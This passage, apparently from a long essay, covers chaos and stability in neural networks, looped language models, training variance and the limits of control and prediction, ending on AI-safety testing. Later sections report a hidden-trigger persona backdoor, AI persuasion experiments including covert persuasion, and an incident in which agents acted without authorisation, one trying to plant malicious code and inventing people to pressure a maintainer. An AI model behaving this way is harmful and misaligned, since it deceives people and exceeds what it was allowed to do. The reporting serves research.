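Laje and Buonomano also estimated Lyapunov exponents in ten networks. Before training, the average was 7.1 per second, enough to enlarge a small difference more than a millionfold in two seconds. On the trained trajectory it fell to 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the same networks received an input they had not been trained on, the average was still 3.1, and most of them became chaotic again after the trained period ended. So training stabilised one trajectory in a system that was otherwise chaotic. Shuffling the trained weights among the existing connections destroyed the stability, so it depended on which connection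 had which weight, not on the overall distribution of weights.

### The edge of chaos in deep networks

In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues calculated the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases of untrained deep networks. Each layer of a wide network multiplies a small difference between two inputs by about g × s, where g is the coupling strength and s is the typical slope, just as each step does in a random recurrent network.

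Suppose this factor is 0.9. After 100 layers, the difference has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its original size, so pictures of a cat and a dog produce nearly the same signal. With a factor of 1.1, the difference would grow about 14,000-fold if nothing limited it, so two almost identical pictures of the cat end up producing unrelated signals. Gradients pass through the same layers in reverse, so they vanish in the first case and explode in the second.

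Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network can learn only if signals can travel all the way through it, so very deep networks have to start close to the boundary, where the factor is 1. A year later, Lechao Xiao and colleagues used this theory to train an image classifier with 10,000 layers and none of the usual stabilising components.

These results concern the starting weights, and training changes the weights. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, points out that a network with well-behaved gradients at the start usually loses them as it learns. He therefore made the Lyapunov exponents part of the training objective, by adding a penalty equal to the sum of the squares of the k largest exponents:

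penalty = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_k²

Gradient descent then pushes these exponents towards zero. In one test, a recurrent network received a stream of random bits and had to report whether the bits from 35 and 70 steps earlier were different. Ordinary training did no better than guessing. Applying the penalty only before training didn't help at this delay, but applying it before training and again for a while during training raised accuracy above 80 per cent. Harder tasks needed more exponents near zero. Applying the penalty throughout training could worsen performance.

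Xie and colleagues' work on heavy-tailed connections suggests that a network doesn't need to be tuned so finely. They cite an experiment in which deep networks with heavy-tailed weights also stayed near the edge of chaos over a wide range of settings, and trained most efficiently there.

Most current models rely on their architecture, especially residual connections and normalization, to keep signals under control. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied what normalization does when a model applies the same attention block repeatedly. They proved that one loop can multiply a small difference by at most

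(γ/R) × (1 + η‖J‖)

where R is the smallest length of a token's state before normalization, γ is the largest learned scaling factor, η is the step size, and ‖J‖ is the most that attention alone can stretch a difference. If an update makes the state longer, R rises and the limit on growth falls.

In their Sudoku experiments, normalization brought the largest exponent close to zero, and only models with exponents near zero were highly accurate. The most accurate models were weakly chaotic, with exponents of about 0.1 per loop, so a small difference would grow only about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training. However, their models lacked several components of a normal language model, including the feed-forward blocks that Jaca and colleagues found to amplify differences.

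### Looped models designed to be stable

A looped model can fail in training because its state grows without limit. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced this to the part of the loop that carries the old state forward. They wrote each loop as

h_(t+1) = A·h_t + B·e + R(h_t, e)

where h is the state, e is the input and R contains the usual attention and feed-forward blocks. If A multiplies some component of the state by 1.2, that component grows 18-fold in 16 loops unless R counteracts it. Earlier designs either fixed the factor at exactly 1 or left it free. In the runs that failed, the model had learned a factor of 1 or more.

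Parcae uses a formula for A that keeps every factor between 0 and 1, whatever the model learns. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. The basic looped model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version with extra normalization at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five.

The constraint prevents runaway growth but not necessarily chaos. The 1988 random network also has a term that shrinks the state, and it can still be chaotic. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a model whose state stays on a sphere and so can't grow, but two trajectories on the sphere can still move apart.

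A stronger guarantee requires the loop to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together. Such a loop has a single fixed point for each input and reaches it from every starting state. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for contraction. If the blocks stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor L, and the model multiplies the result by α before the next loop, the loop is a contraction whenever αL is less than 1.

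They chose not to enforce the condition, because a model that contracts too strongly can't represent complicated functions. Instead, they started with a small α and let training change it. The trained model usually settles, but on some inputs it oscillates around a fixed point without reaching it. To deal with this, the software moves only part of the way to each new state:

next state = η × (model's output) + (1 − η) × (current state)

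Suppose each loop overshoots the fixed point and lands on the other side, 1.2 times as far away. With η at 0.5, the multiplier changes from −1.2 to 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5, or −0.1, so each loop now shrinks the distance to a tenth. The fixed point doesn't move. This works for oscillations, but not if the state moves away from the fixed point in one direction.

The model stops looping once its state barely changes, so it runs more loops on harder problems. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* shows that attention patterns also stop changing when the state settles, so each further loop draws on the same parts of the text in the same way.

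### Does stability cost capability?

The stable looped models did better than earlier ones on most of these tests. Prairie and colleagues report that Parcae had up to 6.3 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, than earlier looped models of the same size. Movahedi and colleagues' model solved 94 per cent of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with a reported 75 per cent for an earlier looped model with the same number of parameters, 7 million. It also did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, but slightly worse on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

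Forcing a model to settle can still lower its accuracy. Tomihari and Karakida tested models in which every update lowers an energy-like quantity, so the state must settle. These models had negative Lyapunov exponents and lower accuracy. A milder penalty that pushed ordinary models in the same direction also lowered their accuracy, but limiting how far each weight matrix could stretch a signal improved it.

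Stability is also in tension with memory. A network that has to remember which of two buttons a person pressed needs at least two stable states, and differences must grow somewhere near the boundary between them. If differences between the network's states always shrank, it would eventually lose the memory. *Flexibility in motor timing constrains the topology and dynamics* examines networks that control timing, trained by the methods of Sussillo and Abbott and of Laje and Buonomano, and finds a trade-off between resisting disturbances and being able to speed up or slow down.

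The evidence is consistent if we distinguish keeping the state bounded from making all differences shrink. Bounding the state seems to do little harm and often helps. Making all differences shrink can remove abilities that a task requires, though this matters less for a puzzle with one solution. We don't yet know how much it matters for large general-purpose models, because Movahedi and colleagues tested only puzzles and similar algorithmic tasks. These results also don't show that a capable model has to be strongly chaotic, since the best exponents were near zero.

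### Gradient descent as a chaotic map

Gradient descent is also a rule applied over and over, so it can be chaotic even if the network it trains is not. Consider a model with a single weight, x, and the loss x³/3 − x²/2. This has a minimum at x = 1, and its slope is x² − x. With a learning rate η, each training step is

x → x − η(x² − x)

Rescaling x turns this into the logistic map, with r = 1 + η. At a learning rate of 1.8, training settles at the minimum. At 2.3 the weight jumps back and forth between two values on either side of the minimum, and at 3 it moves chaotically. Above 3, the weight eventually diverges to minus infinity from almost every starting value.

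Something similar can happen in larger models. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* notes that gradient descent goes through a series of period doublings into chaos in simplified, exactly solvable deep networks. In realistic networks, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent often drives itself to the first of these period doublings. The curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η, where the weights begin to overshoot, and hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly.

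Still, most training runs are not chaotic in the strict sense. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero so that the weights settle, and they end training after a fixed number of steps. They also calculate each step from a random sample of the data, which adds noise. The practical question is how much small changes in the training set-up alter the finished model.

### A fractal boundary between success and failure

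A learning rate that is too high can make training fail completely. In 2024, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein mapped the boundary between success and failure for small networks with one hidden layer. He gave the two layers of weights separate learning rates, trained a network for every pair of rates on a fine grid, and coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged.

The boundary was a fractal, with new detail at every scale as the magnification increased by a factor of more than ten billion. Famous fractals such as the Mandelbrot set arise in the same way, by repeating a simple rule and recording whether the result stays bounded. The boundary's dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 in different versions of the experiment. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a filled area has dimension 2.

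As with the settling times of looped models, setting the values more precisely reduces the uncertainty less than it would at a smooth boundary. This is a problem only near the boundary, so a developer who stays well inside the region where training works can be confident that it will converge. Designs like Parcae make failure easier to avoid because they work over a wider range of learning rates. The map shows only whether training succeeds, not how the trained model will behave.

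### Tiny changes early in training

Even when training succeeds, a tiny change at the start can lead to very different final weights. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change a computer can store, made the trained models differ about as much as if they had started from entirely different random weights.

The sensitivity is greatest early in training. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at various points in training, then finished training the copies on the same data in different orders. They then blended the weights of the two finished copies in varying proportions. When the copies were made at the very start, the blends performed badly, so training had led to two distinct solutions. The blends worked as well as the originals if the network was trained for some time before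 being copied, and for standard image classifiers that point came early in training.

Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 when they made extremely small changes to the weights. Early in training, these changes reliably sent otherwise identical runs to different solutions, so the team calls this phase chaotic. The effect faded rapidly as training went on. This resembles transient chaos more than the logistic map at r = 4, where the sensitivity never ends.

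Networks with different weights can behave the same way. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Sussillo and Abbott trained the same network five times from different starting weights, and it produced the same wave each time. About 50 combinations of the output weights ended at the same values in every run, while the rest varied.

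### Same score, different behaviour

In other cases, two training runs get nearly the same score on the usual tests but behave differently outside them. The random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so developers can study these differences by changing only the seed.

In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, each with a different random seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Many different rules fit the training data about equally well, and the seed helped determine which one a copy learned.

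Seeds can affect how a looped model works as well as what it answers. Movahedi and colleagues trained an earlier design to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and to determine when to stop computing. Its average accuracy on long sequences was 96 per cent, but only a few seeds produced a model that adjusted its computing time to the problem. The other seeds produced models that always used the maximum.

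Some of the differences matter for safety. In late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to adopt the persona of a particular US president when given that president's numerical code. They left some presidents out of the training data. With some seeds, the model generalised to the missing presidents and adopted their personas when given their codes, but with others it never did. A hidden trigger of this kind would be hard to find by inspecting the training data, because neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears there.

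These are selected examples, and such large differences between seeds are not typical. In a 2025 study, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Performance and the course of training were generally very consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. Seeds probably matter most when the training data don't determine a behaviour, or when a model is only just capable of learning something. Rosie Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models actually become gradually more likely to be learned as model size increases. At intermediate sizes, some runs learn the ability and others don't, so testing only one run at each size can make the change look sudden.

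### The regularity of average loss

The average loss of a language model is much easier to forecast than its individual behaviours. Researchers commonly fit it with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022:

loss = E + X/N^x + Y/D^y

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities come from fitting the formula to smaller models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In the 2022 fit, x was about 0.34, so using ten times as many parameters reduces the second term to less than half its size.

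OpenAI used a similar method to predict the final loss of GPT-4 (released in 2023) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Prairie and colleagues found that in their stable looped models, the best number of loops and the best amount of data for a fixed training budget both follow power laws. They also found that a trained model's loss falls exponentially towards a floor as the model runs more loops.

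Loss is regular partly because it is an average over an enormous number of predictions. One run may be better at chemistry and another at poetry, but much of the difference cancels out. A behaviour that few test questions involve barely affects the average, so a model that has the behaviour and one that lacks it can have nearly identical losses.

Developers can estimate how much a behaviour varies between random seeds by training a small model many times. Repeating the largest training runs is usually too expensive, so they have only one run. They can forecast its loss before training begins, but they have to test the finished model to find out which of several possible behaviours it has learned.

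## Can a chaotic system still be controlled?

People can control some chaotic systems even if they can't predict them far ahead. They do this by measuring the system repeatedly and correcting each error while it is still small. Chaos can even help, because a tiny correction at the right moment has a large effect later. But the controller has to act quickly enough and be able to influence the right variables, which is easier in a digital network than in a brain or the atmosphere.

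### Holding a chaotic system on an unstable cycle

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion with only small adjustments to one parameter. The method relies on the unstable cycles inside a chaotic attractor, the same feature that Freeman used in his theory of smell. The controller picks a cycle that would give good performance, waits until the system comes close to it, and then nudges the parameter so that the system moves onto the cycle instead of away from it.

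The logistic map, x → r·x(1 − x), is chaotic at r = 3.9. Its simplest unstable cycle is a fixed point at 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744. The slope of the rule there is 2 − r, or −1.9, so each step nearly doubles a small deviation and reverses its sign. Raising r slightly increases the next value of x by x(1 − x), or about 0.19, times the change in r. Near the fixed point, therefore:

next deviation ≈ −1.9 × (current deviation) + 0.19 × (change in r)

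The controller has to change r by about ten times the current deviation to make the next deviation zero. If x is 0.005 too high, the controller raises r by about 0.05 for one step.

| Step | x without control | x with control | r for the next step, with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7486 | 0.7486 | 3.9498 |
| 1 | 0.7340 | 0.7434 | 3.8978 |
| 2 | 0.7615 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 3 | 0.7084 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
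| 4 | 0.8057 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 5 | 0.6106 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |

The first nudge leaves a deviation of about 0.0002 because the formula treats a curve as a straight line. A much smaller second nudge removes nearly all of it.

The controller doesn't need perfect measurements. If it misreads x by 0.001, the nudge is slightly wrong and the next value misses the fixed point by about 0.002. But it then measures x again, so the errors don't accumulate. A forecast that started with the same error would be useless after roughly 14 steps.

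The main drawback is that the controller must wait for x to come close to the fixed point. If it may change r by at most 0.05, x must be within about 0.005. At r = 3.9, x ranges over about 0.88, so it takes on the order of a hundred steps to enter that window by chance. Halving the largest allowed change roughly doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues found that the wait grows somewhat faster than this in the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables. *The control of chaos*, a later review, discusses ways of steering a trajectory towards the target instead of waiting for it to arrive.

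Noise can also disrupt control. The system stays near the target if the noise is always small compared with the nudges, but an occasional large disturbance can knock it away. It then wanders chaotically until it comes back and the controller can regain control. In simulations with noise, the Hénon map stayed close to its fixed point most of the time, with occasional bursts of chaos.

Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an advantage for a designer. If a system has a stable cycle, small nudges change that cycle only slightly, but they can make a chaotic system follow any of many different cycles. The same machine could then do several jobs without a redesign. They speculate that brains may need chaos for this flexibility, though their paper contains no evidence about brains.

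The controller can estimate the unstable cycles and the effects of nudges from recordings, so the method doesn't require the system's equations. Experimenters have since used such techniques to control lasers, chemical reactions and vibrating magnetic ribbons.

### What a controller needs

How fast does the controller have to be? Suppose it measures the state with an error ε, small errors grow at a rate λ, and the largest deviation it can correct is D. The time τ between corrections then has to satisfy

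ε × e^(λτ) < D

This is the formula for the prediction horizon again, but the forecast only has to last until the next correction. In the example, D is 0.005 and errors grow 1.9-fold per step near the fixed point. If there is no other noise, a controller that measures x to within 0.0001 can wait about six steps between corrections.

Some systems complete a cycle before the equipment can measure the state and apply a nudge. For these systems, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) proposes calculating each nudge one or more cycles ahead. This gives the equipment more time, but errors also have longer to grow.

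The controller's input must also affect every direction in which errors grow. For example, if a controller can change r in only one of two separate chaotic logistic maps, it can hold that map at its fixed point, but the other stays chaotic however precisely the controller measures it. In a connected network, one input may influence many variables, so the controller may not need a separate input for each direction in which errors grow. But the more such directions there are, the more exact the corrections usually have to be.

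Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the original method to systems with more variables in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*. In practice, though, it still matters whether small differences grow in one direction or in hundreds. The language-model loop had only one such direction at the strongly chaotic setting that Jones measured in detail, while in large random networks the number of these directions grows with the number of neurons.

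Digital networks are much easier to control than brains because their operators can read and change every variable, and can pause the network between steps for as long as they need to calculate a correction. Nobody can do this with a brain. In the simulated rat cortex of Nolte and colleagues, two runs were already far apart after 20 milliseconds, so a device holding a similar piece of living cortex to an exact pattern of spikes would have to measure and correct thousands of neurons within a few milliseconds.

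The operators also have to know which state they want. For the logistic map that state is a number, but for a language model the goal might be "answer honestly", and nobody has a complete description of the internal states that correspond to answering honestly. This difficulty would be the same if the model were not chaotic.

### An attempt to control chaos in brain tissue

In 1994, Steven Schiff and colleagues reported that they had controlled chaos in slices of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They bathed the slices in fluid with extra potassium, which made the neurons fire together in bursts at irregular intervals. Similar bursts appear between seizures in people with epilepsy, so the experiment suggested a new kind of treatment.

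Schiff and co-workers plotted each interval between bursts against the one before. Two equal intervals in a row give a point on the diagonal, so a perfectly regular rhythm would stay at one point there, called a fixed point. In the recordings, successive points sometimes approached a spot on the diagonal and then moved away in growing steps, alternating between the two sides of the diagonal. The researchers took this as a sign of an unstable fixed point, and therefore of chaos.

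The researchers had no parameter to adjust, so they pushed the system towards the fixed point by using brief electrical pulses to trigger bursts at chosen moments. The intervals between bursts became much more regular. Pushing the system away from the fixed point, which they called anticontrol, made the intervals less regular. Anticontrol might be useful against seizures, in which neurons fire too regularly.

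A year later, Christini and Collins (1995), in *Controlling Neuronal Noise Using Chaos Control*, got much the same results from a model without chaos. They simulated a single neuron that fired every 0.761 seconds, then added noise to vary the intervals. The model has no unstable fixed point, but its intervals passed the test for chaos that Schiff and co-workers had used. In ten long simulations, apparent fixed points were about as common as in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. Control made the intervals more regular, and anticontrol made them less regular.

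Christini and Collins then replaced the neuron with a list of random numbers, and control still seemed to work. A pulse can make the next burst come early but can't delay it, so the method mostly shortened the long intervals between bursts. A heart pacemaker that fires only when a beat is late does the same thing, and building one doesn't require chaos theory.

Other work supports the criticism. According to Christini and Collins, Schiff's own group reported in *Stochastic versus deterministic variability in simple neuronal circuits* that most recordings from similar slices showed no evidence of deterministic structure. *Stochastic neural network model for spontaneous bursting in hippocampal slices* describes a network that bursts at random and reproduces the effects of control, regular pacing and anticontrol.

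In *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus Using Chaos Control*, Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003) tried again with better methods. They first tested their software on the Hénon map without noise, where it needed a nudge on only one step in 18. The brain slices were much harder to control. The basic method made the bursts only slightly more regular. A version that kept updating its estimate of the fixed point did better, but it needed frequent pulses and achieved tight control only for short stretches. The slices were noisy, and their behaviour drifted over time.

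When Slutzky and colleagues set the software to tolerate only very small deviations, it triggered nearly every burst, and the results looked much like those in the 1994 paper. That paper did not mark which bursts were triggered and which were natural, so Slutzky's team suspects that the 1994 controller may also have been stimulating all the time.

They did find some evidence that the fixed points were real. When they forced the slice to burst at the interval of a supposed fixed point, the next natural intervals typically differed from it by 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for an arbitrary interval. However, the difference was clear only when the arbitrary interval was shorter than the fixed point. Bursting faster may simply tire the tissue, which would lengthen the next interval.

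So successful control is not evidence that a system is chaotic. Christini and Collins also conclude that if the same technique regularises both chaotic and noisy tissue, doctors may not have to determine which kind they are treating before they use it.

### Changing the rules instead of steering the state

A controller can also remove the chaos by permanently changing a parameter. One of the experts whom the neuroscientist Nicole Rust consulted for an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, explains this with Edward Lorenz's simplified model of moving air, which has three variables and three parameters. Adjusting the parameters is less direct than pushing the state, but the expert calls it much more powerful because it can eliminate the chaos. At Lorenz's usual settings the model is chaotic, but lowering one parameter from 28 to 10 makes the air settle into steady circulation.

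Once the parameter has changed, nobody has to monitor the state, but the system may no longer do what it did before. In the logistic map, a fixed point at x requires r = 1/(1 − x) and is stable only when r is between 1 and 3, so stable fixed points must lie below two-thirds. No constant value of r can therefore make 0.744 stable. Keeping x there requires repeated measuring and nudging, but if the goal is only to stop x from fluctuating, lowering r to 2.8 once is enough.

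Operators can retrain a network to remove its chaos, or change settings such as temperature. But changes made for other reasons can create chaos, as steering did in some of Jones's language-model loops.

### Is the brain as uncontrollable as the weather?

In an essay, Rust asks whether chaos might make some brain disorders untreatable. Seizures, psychosis and depression could be to the brain what hurricanes are to the atmosphere, and people have not managed to control hurricanes.

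Weather forecasting has improved enormously since the 1940s, but nobody can steer a hurricane, though people have tried. In the mid-1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin asked the US government to fund computers that would first predict the weather and then help control it. In 1947, a government team called Project Cirrus dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. According to The Transmitter, the storm then turned 130 degrees and hit Georgia. Another programme, Project Stormfury, began in 1962 and ran for decades without success.

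The 1947 episode also shows how hard it is to learn from an intervention in a chaotic system. Hurricanes often turn by themselves, and the team couldn't run the same storm again without the dry ice to see where it would have gone.

These failures probably had causes besides chaos. The Cirrus team had a small input, crude measurements and no way to correct the storm's course once it had turned. A controller with those limits would also struggle with many systems that aren't chaotic.

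Some of the 14 experts who responded to Rust are doubtful about the brain for similar reasons. One compares it with a magnet, which physicists can control with a single magnetic field. The equivalent for a neural network would be a complicated pattern that excites some cells and inhibits others, and experimenters have no tools for producing it. This expert considers that a serious problem even leaving chaos aside. Another says that predicting specific brain states far in advance is fundamentally impossible. Rust accepts that in some cases people may be unable to control the brain well enough to treat it.

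Most of the experts are more hopeful, often because the brain regulates itself. One expert studies the neurons that drive the stomach rhythm in crustaceans, which keep working through temperature changes of more than 20 degrees Celsius. If a disease results from a fault in one of the brain's regulating mechanisms, repairing that fault might let the brain correct the remaining problems itself. The expert who suggests this warns that the mechanisms are intertwined, so repairing one could damage another.

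Kanaka Rajan, a theorist who studied how input suppresses chaos in random networks, points out that brain circuits seem to reduce their own chaos when an animal pays attention to a stimulus. Rajan concludes that the chaos is "a feature we can control" rather than a fault.

Existing medical treatments are the best evidence that a chaotic system can be controlled. Electrical stimulation can reduce tremor, seizures and depression in some patients, although doctors can't predict what individual neurons will do. Slutzky and colleagues report that stimulating the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain to the organs of the chest and abdomen, at least halves the number of seizures in about 35 to 40 per cent of patients, and that nobody is sure how it works. Similarly, one of Rust's experts points out that people can't control the weather but can build houses and keep the temperature inside comfortable.

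Whether a chaotic brain can be controlled depends on how much control a person wants. Keeping a brain out of seizures is a modest goal, since healthy brains do it nearly all the time. Making a brain follow one exact sequence of activity is far beyond current tools, but seizure control has succeeded in some patients without it, so such exact control isn't always necessary.

### Pinball and the limits of intelligence

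If chaos limits what people can do, it might also limit a superintelligent machine. Heninger argues that it does, using the example of a simplified pinball game. The ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks as long as possible but can only choose how to launch it.

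Suppose the ball hits a disk slightly off its intended spot, by a distance d. Because the disk is curved, the surface at that point is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R, and the ball's new direction is wrong by twice that angle. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

2 × (L/R) × d = 2 × (5/2) × d = 5d

Each bounce makes an error in aim about five times larger, so an atom-sized error grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces, after which the ball may miss the next disk completely. Aiming five times more precisely would gain only one more bounce, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than the width of an atom. Heninger concludes that greater intelligence can't overcome this limit.

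*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) extends the argument to intelligence in general. It treats prediction and planning as the main purpose of thought, and relies on the fact that even much more accurate measurements let us forecast a chaotic system only a little further ahead. It also finds diminishing returns in chess, where once a program had examined about half a million positions, doubling that number changed its choice of move only about 5 per cent of the time. It concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

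But the same paper acknowledges that small advantages can be decisive. It estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. A trader who could see five seconds further ahead than everyone else could dominate a stock market.

Critics of the pinball argument accept the calculation but not the conclusion about skill. The calculation describes a ball that nobody touches after the launch, but a real player has flippers. Heninger acknowledges that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They can get very high scores without predicting 12 bounces, and good players would use much the same strategy if the number were 13 or 120.

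Even among the three disks, a player could control the ball indefinitely by correcting its path after every bounce. If the player measured its position to a tenth of a millimetre each time, a nearly head-on bounce would increase the error to about half a millimetre before the next correction. So the limit of 12 bounces comes from both chaos and a rule against correcting the path along the way.

Critics also object that the general argument would imply that people can't achieve much either. People live in the same chaotic world and have the same trouble predicting it, yet they have built cities and travelled to the moon. To show that a machine couldn't do much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and chaos theory doesn't show that. Many important tasks, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in software,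 don't involve forecasting a chaotic system.

Still, Heninger is right that some abilities have a ceiling. No machine will be able to predict whether it will rain in Paris at noon a year from now. A plan that depends on such a fact and can't be corrected later will be unreliable however intelligent the planner is. Control of a chaotic system also fails soon after the controller loses contact with it. An opponent can exploit unpredictability, for example by basing decisions on random numbers that the machine can't see. A very capable machine would therefore still have reason to collect fresh information, stay in contact with whatever it was trying to influence, and prefer plans that work in many possible futures.

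### Does chaos make people hard to manipulate?

AI Impacts also suggests that chaos in the brain could protect people from a manipulative superintelligence. Manipulation is easier if the manipulator can predict how someone will respond, so precise, long-term control over a person would be harder for a machine that can't make those predictions.

Experiments with current AI systems show that persuasion doesn't require this kind of prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In one experiment, professional canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Champion debaters also lost to AI, even after practising against it with a coaching tool.

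In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and the coached debaters could match it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of each group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. This approach works on average across many people, so a persuader can use it without forecasting anyone's thoughts in detail. The AI also read each reply before writing its next message, so it could adjust along the way.

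The effects were much weaker months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

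Covert persuasion has worked less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this changed their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

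These limits can't be attributed to chaos, because the studies weren't designed to separate the effects of chaotic brain activity from other causes. People forget arguments, hear new ones from friends and return to old habits, and a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion gets few chances to argue.

They also don't refute the claim about precise, long-term control, because they measured average effects, not whether an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing months later. Chaos may make that harder. But average effects are enough for someone trying to win an election or raise money, and a manipulator who keeps talking to the same person can adjust to each response instead of predicting them all in advance.

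## Which parts of AI safety depend on exact prediction?

Hardly any safety work requires predicting exactly what an AI system will do over a long run. Testers need failure rates, investigators need causes, and engineers who want to rule out an outcome need a limit that holds whatever the system does. Supervisors do have to predict what the system will do, but only until they can next step in.

| Task | What people need to know | How chaos affects it |
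|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | How often the system fails in realistic use | One run gives little information, but testers can still measure rates |
| Reconstructing an incident | What happened, and what would have changed it | Exact reruns need a saved state, but comparing rates still works |
| Guaranteeing that something never happens | That no possible run leads to it | No effect if the guarantee holds on every path the system could take |
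| Supervising a long run | What the system is doing now and could do before the next check | Supervisors may have to check more often |

### What a clean test shows

Developers can't try every possible use of a model before they release it, so they run a sample and count the failures. Suppose they run it 3,000 times, each run is independent, and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

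(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent.

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean runs. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the 3,000-run test would miss the problem 74 per cent of the time, and a million uses would bring about 100 failures.

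This arithmetic is the same whether or not the model is chaotic. Strong chaos can even make rates easier to measure. In the logistic map at r = 4, almost every starting value leads to the same long-run frequencies, so a tester can start almost anywhere. A system with two stable outcomes is harder to sample, because the tester has to find starting points that lead to each.

### How much agents vary from run to run

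Testers increasingly evaluate agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary when the same test is repeated. They ran agents in 12 set-ups on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst overall scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer tests a new model once and finds a 3-point improvement, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

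Results on individual tasks varied far more than the overall score. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on average, and its score typically varied by only 1.5 points between repeats. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5 per cent of the tasks every time, failed 47.1 per cent every time, and got mixed results on the other 37.4 per cent. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5 per cent of them all five times. A few trials are therefore enough to predict whether the agent will solve most of the tasks, but for the rest they give only a probability.

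Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, partly because rounding still differs between runs. It also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent.

Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then used different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes the same pattern in long office tasks, where results varied most on tasks with several applications and many decisions. This shows that early choices matter, but it doesn't show that the agents are chaotic, because random word choices and different responses from their tools could also make the runs diverge.

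### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise for AI agents on a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

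In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

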